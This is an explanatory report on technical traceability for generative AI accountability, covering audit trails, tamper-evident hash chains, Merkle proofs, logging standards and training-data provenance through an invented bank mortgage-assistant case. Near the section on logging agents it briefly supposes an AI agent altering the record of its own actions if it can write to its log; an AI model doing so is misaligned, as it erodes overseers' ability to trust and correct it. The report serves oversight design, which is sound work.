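# Technical traceability for accountability in generative AI, compared with documentation, auditing and interpretability

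## What accountability asks for, and what traceability adds

Technical traceability means keeping records and marks that let someone later establish how a generative AI system produced a particular output. Generative AI systems write text or make images, sound and video. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots and learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. Hospitals, banks and public offices use these systems in work that affects people's lives, and some of the outputs do harm. Someone then has to find out which version of the model was running, what data shaped it, what instructions it had and who decided to release it, but often nobody can. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes internal records that are scattered across different tools or missing because nobody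 made them.

### Accountability

The case for such records rests on an idea of accountability from the study of government. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor must explain what it did and justify it, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the verdict may have consequences for the actor. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a regulator, a court, a customer or an internal committee. A company that publishes a frank account of its mistakes is not accountable in this sense if its readers can neither question nor penalise it.

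Accountability is also used in a looser sense, to mean a good quality of officials and organisations. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue and separates it from accountability as a mechanism, the actor-forum arrangement just described. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, observe that technical researchers who treat accountability as a virtue often try to build "accountable AI", and so look for that quality in the program when they should look at the organisation responsible for the program. When a bank runs a chatbot, for example, only the bank can answer to a regulator.

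Explaining a decision is also different from justifying it. An explanation describes how the decision came about, while a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. Brandes (2026) takes this distinction in *Record Sufficiency* from earlier work on algorithmic decisions, and also draws on American administrative law, where courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and are suspicious of reasons it supplies afterwards. If the courts are right, a record made at the time of the decision is worth more than a later account from memory, even an honest one.

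### Traceability

Engineers used the term "traceability" long before generative AI. The software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, as quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), defines it as the "degree to which a relationship can be established" between separate logical entities. These may be requirements, parts of a system, tests or tasks, especially where one succeeds another. By this definition traceability comes in degrees, and a low degree takes little effort to achieve. For example, a ticket number that links a code change to a request is enough.

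Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, sets a higher standard, under which traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. The records have to connect mechanical facts to the goals of governance and to the human decisions behind the system. Kroll derived these software requirements from uses of the term in AI principles and policy documents from around the world, then compared them with the available tools and found gaps between what traceability requires and what practitioners have. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, link Kroll's principle back to Bovens, treating it as one of the things that make the relation between actor and forum workable.

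For generative AI, traceability is usefully defined as the ability to reconstruct from records which data, model, settings and decisions produced a given output or behaviour. This definition keeps Kroll's aim and specifies what must be reconstructed.

### The bank's mortgage assistant

Ojewale and colleagues work through an invented but ordinary incident. A retail bank deploys an assistant, BankGPT, to answer customers' mortgage questions. It explains products, estimates what customers can afford and directs them to the right staff, while human loan officers keep formal authority over lending.

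The bank's machine-learning team selects a proprietary base model from an outside company. A model risk committee approves the model and a training dataset, and the team then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on old customer-service transcripts and the bank's mortgage policies. Engineers write prompt templates, the standing instructions that surround each customer's question, and choose the settings that control the length and variety of the answers. They connect the assistant to the bank's product catalogues so it can look up current rates and eligibility rules, and add guardrails that block plainly inappropriate content. They first release the assistant behind a feature flag, a switch that makes it available to only some web and mobile users. Updates follow through the bank's automated release pipeline.

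Months later, a customer who followed the assistant's guidance complains after underwriters judge the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. A branch loan officer escalates the complaint, and the risk and compliance teams open an internal review. They need to know which fine-tuned version was serving that channel at the time, which templates and settings were active, how the flag was set, which approvals covered the release, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many current deployments these facts are spread across experiment trackers, release logs, configuration files and email threads. They propose an audit trail, a single time-ordered, tamper-evident record of technical events and human decisions.

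### What a traceable system may still lack

Suppose the bank had kept such a trail. It could still lack several things that people run together with traceability.

Transparency means disclosing information to people who would not otherwise see it. If the bank shows the assistant's trail only to its regulator, the assistant is traceable but not transparent to the customer.

Provenance concerns where a thing came from, whereas traceability in Azarang's scheme concerns how things relate to one another. The bank may be able to tie the bad reply to a model version, a template and an approving manager without knowing which documents the outside company used to train the base model. Azarang adds a level above both, justifiability, which is the only one of the three that a release can fail. A release is justifiable if the evidence available at the time was good enough to support it.

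Monitoring means watching a system while it runs. If nobody opens a trail until a complaint arrives, the trail will let people fully reconstruct the bad advice but will not have helped prevent it.

Explainability concerns why the model produced one output rather than another from a given input. The trail can record the version, the template, the retrieved rates and the exact reply without explaining why the network favoured one mortgage over another. Ojewale and colleagues concede that a trail establishes the order of events but doesn't show that one caused the next.

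Liability is legal responsibility for harm. If the underwriters had caught the problem before it harmed the customer, the trail might show exactly whose waiver let a faulty template through, but there might be no loss to sue over. There can also be liability without accountability, because under a strict liability rule a firm pays whether or not anyone can say what went wrong. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for LLM applications, calls this "punishment without proof".

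### Why generative systems are hard to trace

Rerunning an LLM is a poor substitute for keeping its original reply, because the same question can get different answers a minute apart. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, *P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)*, and the software usually draws one of the likelier candidates at random. If the assistant recommends the unsuitable mortgage in 2 per cent of conversations that open as this customer's did, an investigator who repeats the question fifty times still has a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never seeing the fault, even if the bank has changed nothing in the meantime.

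The bank or its supplier has probably changed something. Providers update a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), safety layers and system prompts after release, and the firms that use the model change their own prompts and document collections. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) add in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* that the leading developers revise their models without publishing a schedule in advance.

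Version numbers provide limited traceability. Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software or to run models and agents. None of them records, by default, a single content-based fingerprint covering the model version, instructions, tools, retrieval set-up and runtime settings, which together determine behaviour. On 16 of the 27 model and agent platforms, the default is a numbered version behind a label that someone can later point to another version. Outsiders can verify even less. *Silent Updates*, quoted by Azarang, studied nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host models, and found that none published enough for an external party to verify that the model being served was the one in the documentation.

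Retrieval also complicates the input. The customer typed one question, but the model received it inside a template, along with what the product catalogue returned. If the bank changed its rates on Monday, nobody can tell from Tuesday's catalogue what the model read on Sunday. However, Azarang expects ordinary software records to be enough when the model version is fixed, the prompts are stored with the source code, the tools never change and nothing is retrieved live. The bank's assistant is far from meeting these conditions, because its catalogue is live and engineers can change its settings.

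### Several firms, one system

Under EU law, the provider is the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it, while the deployer is the party that uses it professionally. Roughly, the company behind the base model is the provider here and the bank is the deployer, but the bank also fine-tuned the model and built an application around it. Chaturvedi and colleagues call those who build the retrieval, prompts and interfaces integrators. Here the bank is both integrator and deployer, but in other cases these are different firms.

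Political theorists and computer ethicists have long discussed the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. A common answer is to hold their organisation accountable instead. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this is no longer enough, because what an AI application does now often results from a chain of organisations, each controlling its own component and passing data to the next. They call the limit of what each organisation can see of this chain the "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. For example, a company that supplies a base model may not know that the model is influencing which mortgages a bank's customers choose, and the bank may not know how the company trained and tested it.

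The chain can differ from one use to the next, because one component's output may decide which service receives the data next. The full list of participants may therefore be apparent only once the output exists, so records of who took part have to come from the run. A firm that does not know whom it will have to answer to also does not know what records to keep, or in what form. Cobbe and colleagues offer no technical solution. They suggest tracking data flows between firms and checking customers' identity and purposes, as banks do, though they caution that the customer checks reveal only a step or two along the chain. Unequal bargaining power adds to the problem, because a provider with thousands of customers depends little on any one of them and can dictate terms, presumably including how much it will disclose after an incident.

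Later work mostly confirms these problems without resolving them. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), firms in the chain do not share what they know about risks, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality, and some risks arise only when components built by different firms interact. Each firm's records could therefore be faultless and still miss those risks. Evidence about which organisations depend on which others is also still underdeveloped, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Percy and d'Avila Garcez are more hopeful. They propose that each layer answer for its own contribution, with documents, certificates and contracts passing assurance down the chain. This would improve on holding the application developer responsible for everything, but Cobbe and colleagues warn that guarantees for separate components may fail once someone combines them.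 To trace such faults, someone must be able to link the different firms' records.

### What an investigator must establish

Back at the bank, the review team has five questions to answer.

1. What happened? The team needs the customer's question, the assistant's exact reply and the state of the system at that moment.
2. Which component caused it? The suspects include an outdated catalogue entry, a careless template, bad advice in the old transcripts, a change to the base model and an unlucky draw in the sampling.
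3. Who authorised it? Someone approved the dataset, the release and each later change, or else a change went through without approval.
4. Did it breach a standard? That could be the assistant's approved scope, the bank's lending policy or the law.
5. What remedy follows? The customer may be due a correction or compensation, the bank may have to withdraw the assistant, and a forum may impose a penalty.

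The list is close to one by the political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in the Cambridge chapter *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*. For Olsen, accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct and to the reasons given for it, and being able to impose sanctions.

The team can answer the first and third of these questions more or less directly from records. For the second, records narrow the possible answers. For example, if a new template went live two days before the conversation, the team can run the old and new templates and compare the results, provided someone kept both. The fourth requires a standard from outside the records, and the fifth depends on a forum with the power to act.

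There are four competing approaches to answering these questions. Layered traceability links records at several levels, from training data to published output, so that an investigator can follow them from one level to the next. Model documentation describes a model or dataset in writing. One example is a model card, which summarises a model's purpose and test results. In a third-party audit, a body independent of both the developer and the deployer examines a system against stated criteria. Technical interpretability explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation.

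### The argument for putting traces first

The case for traceability comes down to a short argument:

1. A forum cannot hold anyone to account for what nobody can reconstruct.
2. Traces permit reconstruction.
3. So traces are necessary for accountability, though not sufficient.

As it stands, the argument is invalid. The conclusion follows only if traces are the only adequate way to reconstruct events, but the second premise makes them just one way. Staff remember things, customers take screenshots, and outsiders can test a system without seeing its logs. Ojewale and colleagues themselves credit external audits and investigative reporting with exposing discrimination in deployed systems despite limited access to internal records. The claim that traces are necessary therefore looks weak for a persistent pattern, because a tester with enough invented applicants could show that the assistant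 steers people on low incomes towards unsuitable mortgages. The claim is much stronger in the bank's situation, which involves a single past reply from a system that samples its answers and has since changed.

The first premise is also open to doubt, because strict liability applies without any reconstruction of the fault, and a forum can penalise a missing record. Azarang points out that auditing standards treat undocumented work as work not done, and a regulator could apply the same rule to a bank that cannot produce an approval. But the bank would then be answering for its record-keeping. Nobody would have learned what went wrong with the advice, and the next customer might receive the same advice.

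The second premise holds only for traces that are complete and true. Brandes relies on a result by Zhao and colleagues about AI agents, which is that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing, even if no one has tampered with its entries. A survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, which Brandes cites, gives some support to this concern. Most of those who reported that record-keeping had changed their organisation described the change as positive, but some described colleagues adjusting the timing and content of records, or falsifying them.

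Traces are not sufficient for accountability. A customer needs a record to challenge a decision, because they cannot contest a rule or an input that nobody recorded. But the record does not give them a right to bring a challenge or, as Brandes notes, a procedure for doing so. If BankGPT's trail were flawless but the customer had no one to complain to, the bank would know exactly what it had done and still not have to answer to that customer.

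## How a layered trace is built and protected against alteration

In work on traceability, "layered" can refer to records at successive levels of a system, from the training data up to the decision to release. These records help someone who has to investigate the system, such as the bank's review team. "Layered" can also refer to several marks on one output, as when an image carries both signed metadata and a watermark (an imperceptible signal that a matching detector can find). Marks help a stranger who comes across the output later.

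### What to record, and who records it

Ojewale and colleagues divide the life of an LLM into five stages. At each stage they specify both technical facts and human decisions.

| Stage | Technical facts | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Source, collection method and licence of each part of the training data; filtering; training settings; test results | Approval to start training; exceptions for particular data sources; terms of release |
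| Model selection | Name and version of the base model; how the firm obtained it; licence restrictions | Intended and excluded uses; who owns the system in production; permission to proceed |
| Adaptation | Dataset version behind each fine-tuning run; human feedback; versions of prompts, retrieval indexes and tools; test results and what they covered | Approval of the data; decision that the system is ready, with any conditions |
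| Deployment | Which version ran where and when; prompts, sampling settings, retrieval and guardrails in force | Who may change the system or roll it back; decision to go live; limits on users or regions |
| Monitoring | When and how much people used the system; repeated tests; signs of drift; incidents | Who handled each incident, what evidence they consulted and what they decided |

For BankGPT, the bank can fill in every row except the first, which only the outside supplier can complete. Ojewale and colleagues design the trail to work with partial information for cases like this. They ask for enough detail for a reviewer to tell when a configuration change could plausibly explain a change in the answers, but not for every low-level setting.

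In their second invented case, a health system uses an assistant to draft notes after patients' visits, and its safety office later finds that follow-up on abnormal test results was often late. Clinicians were supposed to check every draft, so the investigators need to know which version of the assistant wrote the drafts and how often clinicians accepted them with hardly any edits. If the trail covered only the model, the investigators could not distinguish a bad draft from a careless review.

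Software teams already record much of the technical column in tools that track training runs and releases. But developers built those tools for their own use, and the tools often omit who approved a change and why. Ojewale and colleagues add three kinds of human decision to the same sequence as the technical events. An approval authorises a dataset, a model version or a wider release. A waiver permits a departure from a standard control, limited in time or scope. An attestation is a statement of fact, for example that the licences are in order. Each entry records the person responsible, the reason, the model or deployment it covers and the supporting documents.

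With both kinds of event on one timeline, a reviewer can check whether a template went live before or after someone approved it. A forum can also compare the reason a manager gave at the time with the reason the bank gives later. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that rules for high-risk uses could require an approval entry before any deployment.

Chaturvedi and colleagues sort records by who must answer for them. Their framework, LAAF, has four layers in order of distance from the model:

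1. Provenance covers what the model is and where it came from, and only the provider or the party that fine-tuned it can supply this.
2. Application logic covers retrieval, prompts, guardrails and logs, which belong mainly to whoever built the application.
3. Human oversight covers the reviews and overrides of the professionals who work with the output.
4. Governance and redress covers policy, audits, incident response and complaints, for which the deploying organisation answers.

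The two schemes are compatible, since an investigator can use the stages to establish when something happened and the layers to identify whom to ask about it. LAAF also exposes a weakness that a timeline can hide, which is that the bank can order its own staff to keep logs but has no such authority over its supplier. It can only choose another model, negotiate a better contract or rely on whatever the law requires of the supplier. Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability most often breaks down in practice at this boundary, between the first and second layers.

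They derived LAAF from their review of 122 studies, selected from 4,512 search results. They rate the maturity of model cards, datasheets (written descriptions of datasets), retrieval and ordinary logging as high, and that of guardrails, human oversight and organisational governance as medium. They rate watermarking and output-level provenance as only "emerging". Output-level provenance is a record, for each output, of the model version, prompt, retrieved material, configuration and uncertainty. It is close to what the bank's team needs most, but it has no standard format.

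Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that maturity declines steadily with distance from the model. Their ratings don't quite fit this, because the two lowest-rated mechanisms are in the two layers nearest the model. The ratings also rest on fairly weak evidence. Only 28 of the 122 studies scored high on the review's quality scale, and most tests of human oversight took place in simulations.

They describe LAAF as "a synthesis of the surveyed evidence rather than a validated artefact". They say it would count against the framework if a deployment had every layer in place and was still unaccountable in a way the framework could not diagnose. Their example is a dispute over the decision rule itself. A customer who thinks the bank's lending policy is unfair gains little from a perfect record of the assistant following it.

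### Capturing, storing and querying events

The architecture of Ojewale and colleagues has three parts: capture, store and use. Capture relies on emitters, small pieces of code that engineers attach to existing tools. When a training run ends or a setting changes, the emitter sends an entry to the log. For decisions that no tool can observe, such as a waiver, a person fills in a short form. All entries share core fields, including the time, actor, event type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. The store accepts new entries only at the end of the log.

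The bank's review team would use the identifiers to request every log entry about the mortgage assistant's deployment around the date of the complaint. The fine-tuning entries would show the training data, the rollout entries would show which customers had access, and the configuration entries would show the template and settings in use. The team would still have to read the conversation and interview staff to find out why this customer got unsuitable advice.

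Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small Python library to show that engineers can add such a trail to ordinary tools. A few lines of code attach it to a training script that uses Hugging Face, a popular machine-learning toolkit, and the library logs the settings, test results and saved versions of the model. Another component sits in front of a running model and logs requests and replies. A command-line form collects approvals, waivers and attestations, and a checking function reports the first entry that does not fit.

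This shows that the parts can be connected with little code, and the library comes with a short sample log. Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest, but they report no measurements of time, storage or staff effort, and they did not test the library in a working bank or hospital. The library logs a hash of each request and reply, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text, and can add a brief preview. If the customer kept an exact copy of the reply, the bank could use the hash to confirm that the copy is genuine. But the bank could not recover the reply from the hash, so it would need a separate, more closely guarded store of conversations.

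*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) measured the overhead of a similar Python library, which extends the trail to the data that a system retrieves. The library records six types of event: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation. Each event links to the earlier events it depended on, so a reviewer can start from a conclusion and trace it back through the evidence.

Suppose the assistant recommended the wrong mortgage because a nightly job had dropped a column from the bank's rate table. The reviewer would trace the error from the recommendation (decision) back through the model's reply (inference), the catalogue lookup (retrieval) and the nightly job (transformation) to the original table (source). If the log began with the lookup, it would show that the model correctly used the rates it received, and the reviewer could easily miss the dropped column.

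In a test with 10,000 events, AuditWeave took 22.42 microseconds to record each one, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding an entry to a plain list. That is 93 times slower, but a model's reply typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so the user would not notice the delay. Checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. Given these figures, it is hard to argue that tamper-evidence is too slow. However, they are a poor guide to the total resources a trail requires, because they leave out the storage of prompts and documents, the work of connecting each tool and the time managers spend explaining their waivers.

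### A hash chain with four events

Both libraries protect their logs with a hash chain. A cryptographic hash function turns a text or file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. SHA-256, which both libraries use, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

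In a chain, the hash of each entry depends on the hash of the one before:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eventᵢ)*

*H* is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues use the fixed word "GENESIS" in its place.

Consider four entries in the bank's log, with invented details:

1. The risk committee approves version 3 of the fine-tuned model.
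2. A manager waives the suitability test for prompt template 7.
3. Template 7 goes live.
4. The bank opens an incident after the customer's complaint.

The hashes are then:

- *h₁ = H(GENESIS ‖ event₁)*
- *h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ event₂)*
- *h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ event₃)*
- *h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ event₄)*

After the complaint, the manager has a motive to change the second entry to "template 7 passed the suitability test". The altered entry is *event₂′*, and its hash is *h₂′ = H(h₁ ‖ event₂′)*. What a reviewer finds depends on how thoroughly the manager covers up the change.

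| What the manager changes | What the reviewer finds on recomputing the chain |
|---|---|
| The text of entry 2 | Entry 2 fails: its text gives *h₂′*, but the log has *h₂* |
| The text, and *h₂* to *h₂′* | Entry 3 fails, because *h₃* came from *h₂* |
| The same, and *h₃* to *h₃′ = H(h₂′ ‖ event₃)* | Entry 4 fails, because *h₄* came from *h₃* |
| The same, and *h₄* to *h₄′ = H(h₃′ ‖ event₄)* | Every entry passes |

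The last row is the problem because the hash function is public and involves no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also rebuild the whole chain. Rebuilding it would take about four seconds at the speed Nakrani measured for a log of 100,000 entries.

Nakrani ran 2,000 tampering trials, 500 each for editing, reordering, deleting and inserting an event, and the checker caught all of them. As Nakrani acknowledges, the design guarantees this result, so the trials mainly confirm that the code has no bugs. They did not cover a complete rebuild, which Nakrani concedes the library cannot detect by itself.

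Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the manager deletes the fourth entry, the first three still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but this is true only if the reviewer has independent evidence of where the log ended.

Giving the latest hash to an outsider solves both problems. Suppose the bank sends *h₄* to its regulator on the evening it opens the incident. If the manager rebuilds the chain the next day, it will end in *h₄′*, and the regulator will see that this does not match *h₄*. To escape detection, the manager would need a false history that produces exactly *h₄*, and nobody knows how to find one. The regulator needs to keep only 64 characters, which reveal nothing about the bank's customers. The check still works when the log has grown to a thousand entries, because the regulator can recompute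 the hashes of the first four and compare the last of these with the one it holds.

If the manager alters the waiver before that evening's deposit, the bank will lodge the hash of the false version. A later mismatch shows that something changed, but it does not recover the original wording or identify the altered entry, because the rebuilt chain has no visible break. Daily deposits narrow the search, because the first day on which the hashes disagree is the day of the earliest altered entry. An alteration is detected only if someone compares the hashes.

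Nakrani leaves such deposits to future work. Ojewale and colleagues mention outside timestamping services, storage that cannot be overwritten and a shared ledger run by a neutral party. They also suggest digital signatures, which would stop an engineer from forging a manager's waiver. But signatures would not stop the manager in this example, who could sign the new version too.

### Proving one entry among a million

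A hash chain is awkward for proving a single entry to an outsider. If the regulator holds only the latest hash, the bank must hand over every entry from the disputed one onwards, including entries about other customers.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. The bank hashes each of the four events separately, giving *a₁*, *a₂*, *a₃* and *a₄*. It then hashes them in pairs, and hashes the two results together:

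- *b₁ = H(a₁ ‖ a₂)*
- *b₂ = H(a₃ ‖ a₄)*
- *root = H(b₁ ‖ b₂)*

The bank lodges only the root. To prove later that the waiver was in the log, it gives the regulator only the waiver and two hashes, *a₁* and *b₂*. The regulator hashes the waiver to get *a₂*, combines *a₂* with *a₁* to get *b₁*, combines *b₁* with *b₂* and checks that the result is the root.

Each extra level doubles the number of events the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels holds 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 events, so the bank can prove that any one of them is in the tree with 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Nakrani lists lodging Merkle roots among AuditWeave's planned features.

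This kind of proof shows that an entry was in the log when the bank lodged the root, but not that the bank has produced every relevant entry. The bank could give a valid proof of the risk committee's approval while withholding the waiver.

### What an intact log can miss

Hashes protect log entries only after they are recorded. If an engineer changes a setting by hand through a supplier's website, and nobody has attached an emitter to that website, the log will contain no trace of the change and will still pass every check. Nakrani assumes that recording is honest from the start, and hashes cannot remove the need for that assumption. Comparing the log with records that the bank does not control can reveal some missing entries. For example, if the supplier billed for 10,400 replies in a week and the log contains 10,000, the bank would need to explain the difference. This comparison would not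 reveal the engineer's change, because the number of replies would be the same.

A chain also preserves false entries. The manager could have falsely written at the outset that template 7 had passed its test. Nobody would then have altered the record, and the lodged hash would confirm only when the bank recorded the claim. The entry would still have some value as evidence against the manager, who couldn't later deny having made it. But exposing the lie would take a second source, such as a testing system that has no run for template 7.

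Links between firms can fail simply because the firms use different names for the same model. The bank may log a model under the name in the supplier's catalogue, while the supplier's engineers use an internal build number, so nobody can match the two sets of records. Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers. The supplier signs a short reference to an entry in its own log, together with a few facts that are safe to share, such as the model version and the hashes of certain files. An auditor can then check the link without seeing the rest of the supplier's log.

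This is a sensible compromise, but it depends heavily on the supplier, which has to issue the pointer, keep the entry and use its identifiers consistently. If the bank reaches the model over the internet and never receives the weights, it also cannot hash them itself. The pointer then shows only what the supplier said it was running, and the bank has to trust that claim. Tracing the link further back, to the datasets and earlier models behind the base model, requires other methods.

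Even a complete and accurate log may not let anyone reproduce the disputed answer. Recording the random seed (the number that fixes the software's random choices) helps if the bank runs the model itself on the same software and hardware, but much less if the model is hosted by a supplier. Computers round their results at every step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total, and on a busy server that order can depend on how many other requests it is handling. Two identical requests can therefore get different replies, even with random sampling turned off. The supplier may also have retired the version of the model that gave the answer.

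So the bank should store the reply itself and the full input the model received, although this creates problems of retention and erasure because the text contains personal data. Rerunning the system is still useful for estimating how often it gives unsuitable advice. If the team restores the old configuration and gets unsuitable advice in 200 of 1,000 attempts, the customer's case was not a rare failure, and other customers probably received similar advice.

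Finally, Ojewale and colleagues expect a busy system to produce millions of records. They also note that real applications combine models with retrieval, ranking and decision software, each of which may keep its own log. Reviewers will need tools to summarise these records and pick out anomalies, but any such tool may miss an important entry.

### Logging systems that act

An AI agent is a system that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, often by calling tools such as databases, email or payment services. Suppose the bank turns its assistant into an agent that reads a customer's income record, looks up current rates and submits a mortgage application. A log of what the agent wrote to the customer would miss the most important event, the submission of the application.

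Chaturvedi and colleagues exclude agents from LAAF, which assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it. An agent may finish an action before anyone can review it. They suggest that provenance would have to attach to actions rather than text, humans would have to oversee the agent by granting permission in advance and limiting what it may do, and the organisation would need ways to interrupt the agent and reverse its actions.

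The order of an agent's steps is fairly easy to log. It is harder to establish which earlier information a step relied on. auditable's *Architecture*, the documentation of a Python library for logging agents, keeps these apart. Execution links give the order of the steps. Dependency links connect a step to earlier steps whose results it relied on, and each link has one of three grades:

- "Observed" means that the log shows one step reading something that an earlier step had written.
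- "Declared" means that a plan or record states the dependency, but nobody observed it during the run.
- "Inferred" means that the software simply assumes the step relied on everything that came before. This is the default.

If the income record turns out to be two years old, the bank can follow the dependency links forward to find every action that may have gone wrong as a result. Observed links might lead only to the mortgage application, while inferred links would lead to everything the agent did after reading the record, most of which might be unaffected. The grades are useful because an investigator could otherwise mistake an assumption for a finding. Even an observed link doesn't prove that the record influenced the action, because an agent can read a record and then ignore it.

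For each decision, the library signs one entry covering the data the agent read, the model that produced the output, and the action with its cost, then links the entries in a hash chain. It can also log tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to outside tools, but only for servers built with the FastMCP toolkit. These records can show that the agent asked a tool to submit an application and what answer came back, but the lender's own system has to show what happened to the application. The bank should keep the log where the agent has no write permission, because otherwise the agent could alter the record of its own actions.

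### Logging standards

To join their logs, firms need to describe events in the same way. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open project for monitoring software, is developing common names for these events. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers inputs and outputs, performance measures, calls to models and the steps agents take.

The field names are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced "gen_ai.system", the field for the model's supplier, with "gen_ai.provider.name", and later versions added details of tool calls, then MCP, then retrieval. In May 2026 the conventions still had the status "Development", with no public date for a stable version. TrueFoundry, another software vendor, described them the same way in a page online in August.

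OpenTelemetry advises existing software to keep producing the older names unless its users opt in to the new ones. This avoids breaking things, but two firms can both follow the conventions and still label the same fact differently. An investigator who searches only for the new name will miss the older records. The conventions provide only a vocabulary, with no protection against tampering, so the bank would have to separately add a hash chain and its approvals and waivers.

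A more formal standard is also close to completion. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of standard 24970, covers event logging in AI systems generally. It groups the triggers for logging under normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Organisations must decide which events to log based on risk, and explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. According to the draft, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is in use, and logging has costs and can slow the system down.

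The draft leaves a lot to the organisation's judgement. It requires logs to connect related events only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. The order of entries "should" match the order of events where feasible, which in standards language is a recommendation. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, the standard imposes no fixed format, and its data structure is a sample for organisations to adapt. This flexibility suits a standard that has to cover everything from chatbots to cameras, but the bank and its supplier could both comply and still be unable to join their logs unless they also agreed on shared identifiers.

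Voting on the draft ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, and a European directory of standards still listed it at that stage in September. A European companion, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is meant to connect this work to the EU AI Act. It went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for May 2027.

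## Tracing training data and the origin of models

BankGPT's log begins when the bank chooses a base model, so it cannot show what the supplier trained that model on. Suppose the review team suspects that the unsuitable advice came from an outdated mortgage guide once popular on the web. "Came from" could mean four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it means here | Evidence it needs |
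|---|---|---|
| Training use | The supplier trained the model on the guide | Records of what went into training, or a test of the model with a known rate of false alarms |
| Repetition | The reply repeats a passage that the model saw in training | A word-for-word match, and proof that the passage was in the training data |
| Influence | Without the guide in its training data, the model would have replied differently | A comparison with a model that never saw the guide, or a good estimate of one |
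| Retrieval | The assistant looked up the guide while answering | A log of what the retrieval system passed to the model at that moment |

One claim can be true while the others are false. The supplier may have trained the model on the guide without affecting this reply, or the reply may repeat a sentence that appears both in the guide and on many other pages. The bank can tell from its own log whether the system retrieved the guide. To check the other claims, it needs the supplier's help or a way to test the model from outside.

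### Records made during training

Dataset lineage records where each part of a dataset came from, who changed it and how, and which version went into which training run. For the bank's old customer-service transcripts, it would show who removed the customers' names and whether anyone took out calls about mortgages that the bank no longer sells.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a structured list of the datasets, base model, software and settings used to produce a trained model. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that users can check, for example, for libraries with known security holes. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for such lists, now have fields for AI, but few organisations use them, according to *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026).

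An AIBOM that the developer fills in is only as reliable as the developer. A tool can also compile one later from the information posted alongside a model, but it will copy any false statement it finds there. Vandendriessche and colleagues instead have a neutral platform train the model and write the record:

1. An engineer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings. The platform does not let the engineer run any code of their own.
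2. A worker machine downloads the files and trains the model inside a container, a sealed-off software environment.
3. The worker records the settings, the software environment, the computing resources used and the test results.
4. It computes a hash of every input and output and lists the hashes in a signed statement, which ties this model to this dataset. The statement follows in-toto, a framework for documenting each step in a software supply chain.
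5. It writes the AIBOM in CycloneDX format, signs it and stores it with the other files.
6. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures, then hash a model or dataset to see whether it matches the record.

In their tests, training took between 13 seconds for five passes through the data and 231 seconds for a hundred. Producing the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds each time, or 3 per cent of the shortest run and under 0.2 per cent of the longest. These were tiny jobs, but the extra time should stay modest for an LLM. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, takes up 44 terabytes, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026). At one gigabyte a second, hashing all of it would take about 12 hours.

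The evidence on security is thinner. Vandendriessche and colleagues state that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to all its files, but they support this by reasoning through types of attack and give no count of attacks caught and missed. The reasoning is convincing for a file that someone alters after the platform has signed for it. But it depends on an honest operator, a container nobody can break out of and a signing key nobody steals. The prototype signs everything with a single key, so whoever holds that key can certify a false history. Some rival designs use secure areas inside the processor, which reduce the need to trust the operator. These designs require special hardware, and researchers have found leaks in that hardware before.

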